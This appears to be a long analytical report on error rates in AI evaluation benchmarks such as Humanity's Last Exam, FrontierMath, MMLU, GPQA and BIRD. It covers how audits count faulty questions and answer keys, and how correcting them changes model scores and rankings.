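Overall scores rose by about 8 to 12 points, and scores on the revised items by 30 to 40. No model overtook another, although Claude Opus 4.5 had been tied with Qwen3-Max-Thinking and moved slightly ahead.

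The ratio in the last column is an estimate of the share of items whose question or answer changed. The other items stayed the same, so apart from random variation, the overall gain should equal the gain on the revised items multiplied by their share of the exam. For five of the seven models, the estimate is 26%.

This is much less than the 46% of items that Zhai and colleagues list as revised. If text-only questions are typical, roughly four in ten of the revised items changed only in the rationale. The team probably found wrong keys in fewer than 26% of all items, because the 26% also includes items where the team corrected the question but kept the key. Some of these corrections only repaired notation. Any wrong keys among the uncertain items would add to the total.

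#### The part models played

The scores would be misleading if the new keys favoured the models' own answers. Zhai and colleagues say that models provided supporting evidence and experts made the final decisions, but models still played a large part in the revision. One model saw the question, the key and earlier model responses, then wrote what it considered the correct answer. A second chose one of three proposed repairs or rejected them all, and a third checked the repaired item.

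The results give some reason for concern that the new keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give. Assuming that 26% of the items were revised, Grok 4.1 Fast originally scored about 24% on the unrevised items. After the revision, it scored 43% on the revised items. All seven models did better on the revised items than on the rest, though the difference for Gemini 3 Pro was only about one point.

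Another, more innocent explanation is that the exam's filter removed questions that models could answer but kept easy ones with wrong keys. Once someone corrects the key, models can get such a question right. Wrong keys among the uncertain items may also still be lowering scores on the rest of the exam. The scores alone can't show which explanation matters more. To find out, experts who had not seen the models' answers could solve a random sample of the revised items.

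The revision does not appear to have favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose gain on the revised items was the median among the models. The models' stated confidence provides some further evidence about the revision, because it does not depend on the answer key. Every model's average confidence on items with faulty questions rose after the repair, by 1.8 to 11.1 points. This suggests that the new questions were clearer, but not that the new keys were right.

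The models also became better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised items fell from 63 to 28. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is usually overconfident will look better calibrated whenever its score rises, whether or not the new keys are correct.

### What each figure counts

| Figure | Auditor | Items covered | What it counts |
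|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Answers judged to conflict directly with published research |
| 25% | Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Items to which at least one expert objected |
| 18% | Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Items still in dispute after several reviews and the author's reply |
| 15.4% | Phan and colleagues | Whole public set, estimated from samples | Expert disagreement after the organisers had removed or revised some faulty items |
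| 26.7% (668 items) | Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 items | Items confirmed without changes |
| 45.7% (1,143 items) | Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 items | Items with a repaired question, answer or rationale |
| 27.6% (689 items) | Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 items | Items that the reviewers could not settle |
| About 26% | Calculated from the scores in HLE-Verified | Text-only items | Items with a changed question or answer |

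## Error rates found in other expert benchmarks

Nobody but the author had to solve a question in Humanity's Last Exam before its release, so a high error rate there is not very surprising. FrontierMath is more worrying because mathematicians checked every problem for correctness and rechecked a sample, yet the resulting estimate of the error rate was still far too low. Audits of other benchmarks have reported rates from well under 1% to 60%, and much of that range comes from differences in what the auditors counted as errors.

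### FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the original review of the benchmark, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to build. Expert reviewers checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and made sure that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. It compared this rate with ImageNet's, and planned more expert review and more rewards for reporting errors.

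Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reports a 7% error rate for FrontierMath, an estimate from the benchmark's original release. This figure covers problems with a fatally ambiguous question, a faulty answer key or a faulty script for checking answers. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and used 10% as a cautious figure.

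Epoch used the 10% figure to estimate how much of the benchmark was too hard for AI. Across all attempts, AI models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, at least once. (These tiers run from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems.) Epoch estimated that the same models would never solve more than 70%, however often it ran them. Subtracting 10% for errors from the remaining 30% left 20% of the problems too hard for the models.

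As a check, Epoch picked ten problems that no model had solved and had GPT-5 attempt each one 100 more times. GPT-5 solved none of them. The problems may have been too hard, but wrong reference answers would explain the result equally well, because correct reasoning will not lead to a wrong answer however many times the model tries.

#### The 2026 audit

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were correct but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. It released version 2 on 12 June. The table combines the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* with the original number of problems.

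| Part | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The hardest problems seem to have been harder to repair, though they were no more likely to be faulty. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 in the other tiers. By mid-November, Epoch had listed no further corrections.

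#### What the second review missed

If the 2024 sample had the same share of faulty problems as the full set, the second reviewers found about 5 of every 42 faulty problems, or 12%. Reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment found a much larger share of the planted errors, about 30%.

The reviewers are much more likely to have overlooked most of the errors than to have drawn an unlucky sample or reviewed the benchmark before worse problems were added. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the reviewers noticed every fault, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem would be about 0.03%, even in a sample of only 20. The benchmark did grow after the first review, and the later problems may have been worse. But if half of the 350 problems had an error rate of 5%, the other half would need a rate of 79% to bring the overall rate to 42%.

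Better models probably made the difference in 2026. When Epoch announced FrontierMath, no model it tested could solve more than 2% of the problems, so a model's rejection of a key was almost no evidence against it. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could solve 87% of the corrected problems in Tiers 1–3. Suppose a model this strong rejects 13% of the sound problems' keys and, since lucky guesses are so rare, nearly all the faulty ones. When it rejects a key in a set where 42% of problems are faulty, the problem is faulty about 85% of the time:

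0.42 / (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.13) ≈ 0.85.

In 2024, Epoch said that the earlier estimate of 1 in 20 was comparable to the error rate of ImageNet. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, mistakenly applies that comparison to the new figure of 42%.

#### Why 42% is not the share of wrong answers

The 42% is the share of problems that Epoch corrected or removed. Epoch calls the errors "small but critical". By its 2025 definition, an error can be in the question, the reference answer or the checking script, and the list of changes doesn't separate these. A problem counts as corrected even if Epoch only added a missing condition to the question. So the audit found wrong reference answers in at most 42% of the problems, and possibly in far fewer.

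Many of the errors, whatever their type, lowered models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1–3, or about 145 of 290 private problems. Doroshenko, who publishes a newsletter on benchmark results, lists its score on version 2 as 82.46%, or 235 of 285. If its results on the unchanged problems stayed the same, it gained about 90 correct answers on the 123 corrected problems. Some of those problems had wrong answer keys, and others may have had questions that did not determine the expected answer.

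Epoch's October 2025 estimate subtracted 10% for errors. In Tiers 1–3, 43% of the problems needed correction. Subtracting 43% instead would have left no problems out of reach, because models had already solved 57% at least once. The two shares may add up to 100% partly by coincidence, since a faulty problem can still be solvable and a sound one can be too hard.

#### Scores and rankings

Epoch reports that all models score higher on version 2 and rank in a similar order. The Tier 4 scores of three AI systems show to what extent this is true. Digital Applied took the figures for the last two systems from several secondary sources.

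| System | Tier 4, version 1 | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |

GPT-5.4 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.5 by one problem on version 1 and is well behind it on version 2. The corrections cannot explain all of this change. GPT-5.5 solved about 17 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, and Epoch corrected only 12 problems in that tier. Even if GPT-5.5 gained all 12 and lost none, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. Its reported score is slightly higher, so part of the rise must come from chance or a change in how the model was run.

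Tier 4 has about 40 problems, so a score near 60% or 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 or 15 percentage points. Tier 4 is too small to show whether the corrections changed the ranking of models with similar scores.

### Two sets of research-level physics problems

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports error rates similar to FrontierMath's in two expert-written benchmarks. In CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, 30 of the 50 problems (60%) had a defect. In CritPt, which covers most areas of current physics research, 21 of the 56 audited problems (37.5%) had one. The physicists who did the audit left out the other 14 of CritPt's 70 problems because their team lacked specialists for them.

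In these two benchmarks, the physicists reviewed problems whether or not a model had solved them, so the results are error rates for the problems audited. In the other four, they reviewed only problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. For example, they examined 98 such failures among the 202 physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam and attributed 86 to faults in the benchmark. That count is a minimum for the 202 questions, and dividing it by 98 would greatly overstate their error rate.

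One CritPt problem is to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a model of interacting quantum spins, with all coupling constants equal to 1. The problem didn't specify whether the constants multiply Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the energy contains a product of two of these operators, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. The auditors repaired the problem by writing out the formula.

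A solver might still guess the intended convention, and models appear to have done so often. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 61% on CMT-Benchmark over four attempts before the repairs, though only 20 of the 50 problems (40%) were sound. Even if the model solved all 20 every time, it must also have matched the answer key on an average of at least ten of the 30 defective problems, or a third of them. After the repairs, its score rose to 87% on the 49 problems that the team kept.

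For CritPt, the auditors didn't have the official answers, so they worked out their own. The 21 defects must therefore be in the questions. When the auditors marked GPT-5.6 Sol against their own answers, before repairing any question, it scored 83% on the 56 problems, compared with its published score of 32% on all 70. The auditors conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation, not from flaws in the wording. Those differences could include wrong official answers as well as harsh grading, and only someone who can see the official answers can tell how much each contributes.

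Both benchmarks probably had higher error rates than average. The physicists began the audit because the published scores were much lower than they expected from using the models, and benchmarks with many errors tend to produce low scores.

### MMLU-Redux

MMLU is an older benchmark with easier questions, and it contains a different mix of errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, published in 2024, annotators rechecked 5,700 of its multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 57 subjects. They called the result MMLU-Redux. Their protocol has two parts, the first about how clearly the item is presented and the second about its key. An item could have one of these errors:

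- The question is unclear, for example because it refers to an earlier question that is missing.
- The options are unclear, too similar or irrelevant.
- None of the options is correct.
- More than one option is correct.
- One option is correct, but the key names another.

Many of these errors arose after an expert had written a sound question, so an expert reviewing the original exam would not have found them. Most of the unclear options came from software that misread the original source, for instance by splitting one option into two. A question could also lose its correct option when someone cut the options from five to four.

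In virology, 57% of the questions checked had an error, compared with an estimated 6.5% or so for the whole benchmark. The overall rate corresponds to roughly 370 of the 5,700 questions, including 57 in virology. Without virology, it would be about 5.6%. Someone using only the virology questions would need to know the 57% rate rather than the overall one.

The 6.5% includes all five kinds of error, and the share of wrong keys is much smaller. EconoTimes describes an audit of 5,406 questions by Yue and Vance. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys for 85 of these questions, or 1.6%, and adding the errors that the 12 models exposed brings the share to 2.1%.

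MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder, cleaner replacement for MMLU. Its builders removed trivial and faulty questions and added more answer options. But language models wrote many of the new options, and some of these turned out to be correct too. Adding options makes guessing harder, but it can also introduce errors by giving a question a second right answer.

### GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MMMU-Pro and MedQA

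An independent researcher audited GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro in July 2026. According to Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers. The 12% is a maximum and doesn't apply to all the benchmarks. The researcher released cleaned versions of the benchmarks and listed the reasons for the flags, so specialists can check each one.

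The best models reportedly score about 98% on the cleaned versions. As with the medical audit, higher scores after removing the flagged questions are weak evidence that those questions were flagged correctly.

The audit also attributes models' apparent ceiling of 92–93% on GPQA Diamond to the broken questions, but models have since passed that level. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists a score of 95.45% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on its *GPQA Diamond* page as of September 2026. That is equivalent to missing nine of the 198 questions, whereas a ceiling of 92–93% would require about 14 to 16 broken questions whose reference answers no model can match.

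LabIndex, a website about AI benchmarks, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions (about 16) may be invalid. If that is right, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score means it matched the answer key on at least seven of them. This is quite possible, because the intended answer to an ambiguous question may still be the most likely choice, and the questions have been public long enough for models to have memorised some of the answers.

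Recchia and colleagues marked only seven questions in GPQA Diamond (3.5%) as unreliable, after their experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original reviewers had also doubted the answer, and that doubt was already on record when the questions were added to Diamond. The study's experts may have missed other unreliable questions, because their main task was to check and improve deliberately flawed solutions, not to look for wrong answer keys.

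*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged a similar number, six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered, using a statistical measure of how suspicious the pattern of models' answers looks. On these six, weak models seemed to guess almost at random, while strong models converged on one option that the key marks wrong. The researchers point out that GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to be tempting, which could explain this pattern, but a wrong key would also produce it. They counted all the GPQA keys as correct because judging them takes an expert, so six out of 165 is the rate of flagged questions, not an error rate.

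Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* lists MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, among the benchmarks in the work by Truong and colleagues. The share of defects among the questions they flagged is also not MedQA's error rate, because most MedQA questions are far less suspicious than the flagged ones.

### Official exam keys in Taiwan

Human exams have thousands of candidates with a personal interest in challenging a wrong key, a safeguard that AI benchmarks usually lack. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 255,854 four-option questions from 15 years of Taiwan's national exams for civil servants and licensed professions. The Ministry of Examination publishes the official keys.

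Examiners often reuse questions, so the same question can appear in several years with a separately published key each time. Huang and colleagues found 31,312 questions that appeared more than once and compared the keys. Because the order of the options changes between exams, they compared the text of the correct option rather than its letter. They had compared letters in TMMLU+, an earlier Taiwanese benchmark, and found 322 apparent conflicts, only one of which was real.

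In the new benchmark, 27 questions seemed to have conflicting keys. Huang and colleagues examined each one:

| Cause of the apparent conflict | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question depends on a figure that is missing from the text | 14 |
| The keys differ only in spacing or punctuation | 9 |
| The examiners had rewritten the options | 1 |
| The question refers to a case description stored elsewhere | 1 |
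| The official keys really disagree | 2 |

Two conflicts among 31,312 questions is a rate of 0.006%. If each appearance of a question had the same, independent chance of a wrong key, that chance would be about 0.003% or less.

But a question's appearances are probably not independent. An examiner who reuses a question is likely to reuse its key too, including any error in it. Comparing the keys can't detect such an error, however often the question is reused. It is much better at detecting mistakes made in converting the papers to data. The official keys are printed in grids, and if the software reads a grid one cell out of place, every question gets its neighbour's answer. The answers to repeated questions from that exam would then usually conflict with the answers from other years.

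The comparison also misses questions that can't be answered because they depend on missing material. For example, a question about an X-ray can have the same correct key every year, but a model can't answer it without seeing the X-ray. Huang and colleagues removed 6,113 questions that depend on figures before publishing the benchmark. When they later reviewed all 148 subjects again, they found another 2,180 questions that depend on missing material, mostly figures. That is 0.9% of the benchmark, about ten times the rate of apparent conflicts. They had originally checked only whether their filter removed good questions, which are easy to count because the filter lists what it removes. To find the bad questions it had let through, they had to read the benchmark again.

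The ministry had also voided 5,430 bad questions in the raw data, and Huang and colleagues left these out. The very low conflict rate therefore describes only answer keys that had already passed official scrutiny.

Exams without this scrutiny can be less reliable. McGee and colleagues found wrong answer keys for two of the 73 multiple-choice questions in their statistics exams, or 2.7%. The true rate could be higher, because they rechecked only the questions that nearly every model had missed.

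### Which rates can be compared

The table lists the main figures for benchmarks other than picture sets, including a few from earlier audits. "Defect" means a fault in the question, the answer key or the grading unless the entry is more specific.

| Benchmark | Date | Items checked | What counts | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2024 | Random sample | Error needing correction | Mathematicians | About 5% |
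| FrontierMath | 2026 | All 350 | Problem corrected or removed | AI, then human review | 42% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 2026 | All 50 | Defect in question or key | Physicists | 60% |
| CritPt | 2026 | 56 of 70 | Defect in question | Physicists | 37.5% |
| MMLU | 2024 | 5,700, equal number per subject | Any of five errors | Expert annotators | About 6.5% |
| MMLU | 2026 | 5,406 | Wrong key | Earlier expert review plus 12 models | At least 2.1% |
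| GPQA Diamond | 2025 | All 198 | Expert disagrees with the author | Subject experts | 3.5% |
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MMMU-Pro | 2026 | Several versions | Any defect | One researcher | Up to 12% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | Random samples | Expert disagreement after discussion | Students, authors and organisers | 15.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2026 | 138 of 500, chosen by model failure | Serious defect | Engineers | At least 16% of the 500 |
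| SWE-Bench Pro | 2026 | 286 of 731, chosen by a filter | Broken task | AI with a researcher; engineers | 27%; 34% |
| Taiwanese national exams | 2026 | 31,312 repeated questions | Official keys that conflict | Software, then manual check | 0.006% |

The two FrontierMath rows use similar definitions on largely the same problems, so the difference between them mainly shows how much the first reviewers missed, not that the benchmark got worse. The two MMLU rows can't be compared this way because the first also counts unclear questions, while the second counts only wrong answer keys.

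The figures for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt come from the same team and procedure, and both can be compared with the 2026 figure for FrontierMath. In all three cases, the auditors checked all or most of the problems and counted faulty questions as well as faulty answers, except that the CritPt figure leaves out wrong answer keys. The results suggest that about four in ten problems or more can be defective in a research-level benchmark, even when specialists wrote it. Three benchmarks are too few to show what is typical, especially since suspicion about low scores prompted two of the audits.

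The two coding benchmarks are less comparable. Both figures cover unclear instructions and unfair tests but leave out defects in tasks the auditors didn't review. However, OpenAI selected the tasks differently, so the gap between 16% and 27% or 34% may reflect the selection as much as the quality of the tasks.

The rates for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are both based on how often experts disagreed with a question's author. GPQA Diamond's rate is lower, as expected after two rounds of expert solving, but the two rates are only roughly comparable. The auditors of Humanity's Last Exam solved the questions in full and discussed disagreements with the author, while the experts who rechecked GPQA Diamond were mainly doing another task.

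The Taiwanese figure isn't comparable with any other row because its test only detects conflicts between answer keys. The same test would give FrontierMath an error rate of zero, since each problem there has only one key.

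## How wrong answers and their correction change scores

A benchmark's error rate matters mostly for what it does to scores. Let e be the share of items with wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the chance that it matches a wrong key. The observed score is then

s = (1 − e)a + em,

which gives a = (s − em)/(1 − e).

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and a model matches 2% of those and scores 85% overall. Its accuracy on the questions with correct reference answers is (0.85 − 0.002)/0.9, or about 94%. Nearly ten of the 15 points it lost were on questions with wrong reference answers.

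The result depends much more on e than on m. If the model matched 25% of the wrong keys, as it might by guessing among four options, its accuracy on the sound items would still be about 92%. But it would be 89% if 5% of the keys were wrong, and almost 100% if 15% were. An auditor who knows only that the error rate is between 5% and 15% therefore can't tell whether this model is nearly perfect or gets one question in nine wrong.

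Wrong keys also put a ceiling on scores. With e = 0.10 and m = 0.02, a perfect model scores 90.2%. Differences between strong models also look smaller than they are. A model that is right on 95% of the sound items makes five times as many mistakes on them as one that is right on 99%, but only about a third more of its answers are marked wrong across the whole benchmark.

A model that has memorised the wrong keys can score above this ceiling. If it is right on 90% of the sound items and reproduces 80% of the wrong keys, it scores 89%, four points more than the model that is right on 94%. There is some evidence that some models have memorised parts of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested models on a new set of comparable problems, and the accuracy of some dropped by up to 8%. The drop tended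 to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text. Many models, especially the leading ones, showed little sign of memorisation.

Correcting the keys changes a model's score to (1 − e)a + eb, where b is its accuracy on the corrected items. The score therefore changes by e(b − m), and it falls if the model matched the old keys on those items more often than the new ones. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers the task of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, uses this as a test for memorisation, because a model that was repeating the published labels should do worse on the items whose labels changed. A drop doesn't prove memorisation, though, since a model can make the same mistake as the annotator without having seen the label.

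### When rankings change

If one model leads another by g, correcting the keys reverses their order only if the second model's e(b − m) exceeds the first's by more than g. If 10% of the keys are wrong and b − m is 0.9 for the second model and 0.8 for the first, the difference is one percentage point, so correction can't reverse a larger lead. A ranking is more likely to change when many keys are wrong, when correction raises some models' scores much more than others', or when the models were almost tied.

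Correcting wrong answers often benefits models about equally. None of the seven models tested on HLE-Verified overtook another, although their scores rose by 8 to 12 points, and FrontierMath's ranking stayed similar after corrections to about 40% of its problems. For the ImageNet portion of ImageNet-Hard, Guo found a Kendall's τ of 0.93 between the rankings before and after correction, where 1 means identical rankings. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

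Xiao and Cai kept three models' answers to the RuleArena tax questions and marked them again after correcting 27 of the 300 keys:

| Model | Accepted, original keys | Accepted, corrected keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

The models stayed in the same order, but Gemma closed most of its gap to Haiku. Scores changed only on the 27 corrected items, so b − m was 25/27 for Gemma and 15/27 for Haiku.

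A faulty grader can distort scores far more than faulty answer keys. In another tax benchmark, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every answer when the correct one was zero. When Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, the three models' scores rose from eight or nine accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91. GPT6 Luna fell from first place to last, but it had led by only one answer.

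#### The text-to-SQL audit

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a reordered ranking. Text-to-SQL systems turn an ordinary-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the system's query and the reference query and compares the results.

Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and found that 48 needed correction. They changed the reference query in 41 of these and the question in 19, with some overlap. They then ran 16 systems on both versions. Twelve scores rose and four fell. These are some of the largest changes in rank:

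| System | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |

All three conditions for a reordering were present. Almost half the examples had errors. Correcting them affected scores very unevenly, with CHESS rising from 62% to 81% and SFT CodeS-15B falling from 56% to 52%. The original scores were also close together, with only four points between seventh place and 14th.

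Some of the uneven effects arose because the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates when counting. On two such questions, CHESS had excluded them and was marked wrong, while SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake as the annotators and was marked right. Correcting the reference answers reversed these marks.

The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This estimate is rough because it covers 16 systems, and the true value could be as high as about 0.7. An AI reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 also helped with the corrections, which may favour systems that write queries the way o3 does. An unrepresentative sample is unlikely to be the main reason for the low correlation, because the original ranking on the 100 examples agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (0.85).

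*SALUS* (2026) estimates how large a lead on BIRD must be before errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain it. Correcting one of N items can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/N. If each correction is equally likely to favour either system, the standard deviation of the total change is at most 2√(e/N), where e is the share of keys that are wrong. With half of the 1,534 keys wrong, the standard deviation is at most 3.6 points, so a lead of less than about seven points (two standard deviations) could be due to errors alone. *SALUS* finds that the top system's lead over each of the next 20 is within its own threshold of this kind. Since systems tend to get the same items right, the real uncertainty is smaller, and some of these leads may be genuine.

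Rankings on BIRD's development set and its hidden test set agree more closely (τ = 0.66) than *SALUS* predicts they would if the hidden set were clean (τ = 0.41). This suggests that the hidden set has similar errors and so isn't an independent check, although *SALUS* may instead have overestimated the noise in the development set.

### What clean benchmarks reveal

Developers often retire a benchmark once the best models score about 95%, assuming that the remaining failures mostly come from bad items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested this assumption by cleaning samples from 15 older benchmarks. They call the cleaned sets *platinum benchmarks*, meaning that a model could score 100% on them.

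The assumption held for some benchmarks but not for others. In SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, models made an average of 18.8 mistakes before the cleaning and 4.3 after it, so bad items had caused about three-quarters of the mistakes. In GSM8K, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. In a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

Each of the 24 models, all current in January 2025, still made at least one mistake on the 274 remaining GSM8K problems, and the worst made 19. A developer who needs a reliable model would want to know about these mistakes, which are hard to see when faulty problems cause half of the apparent failures.

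Clean items also make it easier to see why models fail, because every answer marked wrong is a real mistake by the model. One problem asks how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students. The answer is exactly 737, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded it up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems and found that the model made this rounding error 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. With the original answer keys, a researcher could easily have dismissed the bus error as another bad item.

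### Rechecking only the items that models miss

To save time, Vendrow and colleagues inspected only the items that at least one of several models had missed. They note that their error counts are therefore minimums, since a bad item goes unnoticed if every model gives the expected answer.

The score formula shows how much this shortcut inflates a model's score. Suppose auditors recheck every item that one model missed and correct the wrong keys they find. The model gains eb, as it should, but it keeps the em it earned by matching wrong keys. Its corrected score is

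(1 − e)a + em + eb,

which is too high by em. For the model with m = 0.02, the excess is only 0.2 points. For the one that memorised 80% of the wrong keys, it is eight points.

In Guo's study of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo added the correct labels to the accepted answers but kept the old ones. When Guo accepted only the correct labels, on the images that had any, the score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. That change made 26% of the answers previously marked wrong right, but it made 13% of those previously marked right wrong, because they named things that weren't in the picture.

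Using several models reduces the bias, because a wrong key then goes unnoticed only if all of them match it. *KisMATH* (2025) used only one model, o3, to find suspicious items among 1,000 GSM8K problems. It corrected 11 answers and removed nine ambiguous questions, together 2% of the total. Vendrow and colleagues, who used several models, corrected one answer and removed 26 questions in a sample of 300, together 9%. The extra models can't explain all of this difference, since Vendrow's team found proportionally fewer wrong answers. The team probably also had a stricter standard for what makes a question clear.

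#### Checking the matched items too

*BioEVAL* also checked questions that the models got right. After testing 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, it took the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all of them had. It shuffled the two sets together so that reviewers from 17 research groups couldn't tell which was which.

| Questions | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
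| 20 that the fewest models answered correctly | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 that all models answered correctly | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The organisers withheld the 21 questions marked for revision or removal and recalculated the scores on the other 359, without running the models again. The reviewers mostly complained that the hard questions had ambiguous wording, vague superlatives such as "least important", or a second defensible answer, so the 21 should not all be counted as having wrong reference answers.

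Even so, five of the questions that every model had answered correctly, a quarter of the total, needed work, and an audit of failures alone would have missed them. Withholding these five barely changed the scores. The best model scored 90.0% on the 359 remaining questions and would have scored 90.1% with the five included. Withholding the 16 hard questions would have raised its score by almost four points if it had missed all of them.

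The design leaves a gap because nobody audited the 340 questions between the two extremes. Checking a random sample of all the items a model matched would give a fairer score. Suppose a model matches 850 of 1,000 keys, and auditors find two wrong keys in a random 100 of those matches. About 17 of the 850 matches are then undeserved, and the model's score is about 1.7 percentage points too high. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only two errors, and the true number of undeserved matches could be anywhere from about two to 60.

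If some scores fall after an audit, that suggests it covered both kinds of item. When Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample, four of their 16 systems lost points.

### What to do with a defective item

| Treatment | Effect on difficulty | Comparison with old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | The task stays the same | Mark the stored answers again |
| Rewrite the question | It can become easier or harder | Collect new answers |
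| Remove the item | The set usually gets easier if auditors looked mainly at failures | Recalculate old scores on the remaining items |
| Mark it as uncertain | The task stays the same | Report scores with and without these items |
| Accept several answers | Matching becomes easier | Mark the stored answers again |

Correcting the answer key is the cleanest solution when the question is sound, but many items need more. One BIRD question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest third lap. The reference query sorted the lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes below two minutes. The question also didn't specify which year's race to use or whether to give the driver's name or number. Jin and colleagues rewrote both the question and the query, then added an invented 11-minute lap to the database so that sorting as text would produce a wrong answer.

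A ranking can change depending on what gets corrected. Correcting only the queries, and not the questions, produced a ranking that had a correlation of just 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. A correct query for a badly worded question still penalises systems that interpret the question differently.

Rewriting an item can also change the task. One RuleArena question about airline baggage allows several ways of allocating the bags. Asking for the cheapest allocation gives the question a single answer, but Xiao and Cai note that a model then has to solve a problem that wasn't in the original.

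Models must answer again whenever a correction changes something they see. OpenExempt, the benchmark on debtors' property, includes some of its own reference answers as solved steps in later tasks. Xiao and Cai tested 69 cases with an adapted question. Haiku 5.5 answered 50 correctly with the original steps, 68 with corrected steps, and all 69 with no steps. Regrading its first answers would not have revealed this difference, because the faulty steps had already led it to wrong answers.

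Repairing a bad question can mean writing a new one, so removal is often the only practical choice. Vendrow and colleagues removed every badly written question for this reason. A hard benchmark can stay hard after bad items are removed. Guo took 5,735 images that most classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that two separate relabelling projects agreed were correctly labelled and showed only one kind of object. The accuracy of 36 other models was 22% on the full set and 44% on the images Guo kept.

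Removing items can change a ranking even if nothing was wrong with them, because a smaller test is noisier. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) allowed for this when it cut a truthfulness benchmark from 790 pairs of answers to 476, removing pairs in which superficial features gave away the true answer. The new ranking of 14 models had a correlation of 0.915 with the old one. Random cuts of the same size gave an average correlation of 0.961, but 8% of them changed the ranking more than the actual cut did, so the change may be due only to the smaller number of pairs. The same comparison would be useful after any removal of items with wrong keys.

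Accepting several answers is right when each is defensible, but keeping a wrong answer on the accepted list to preserve old scores inflates results, as Guo found. Marking disputed items as uncertain avoids deciding them too early. If 5% of the items are uncertain, reporting the score with and without them shows readers how much those items affect it.

### Versions and rescoring

Every correction makes old and new scores harder to compare, so a corrected benchmark needs a new version number, and every published score should state which version it used. Audits should also state which version they checked. Jin and colleagues found errors in 62.8% of the 121 examples they checked in Spider 2.0-Snow, another text-to-SQL benchmark. They used the answers from August 2025, which the benchmark's maintainers updated in October, so the figure may not describe the current version.

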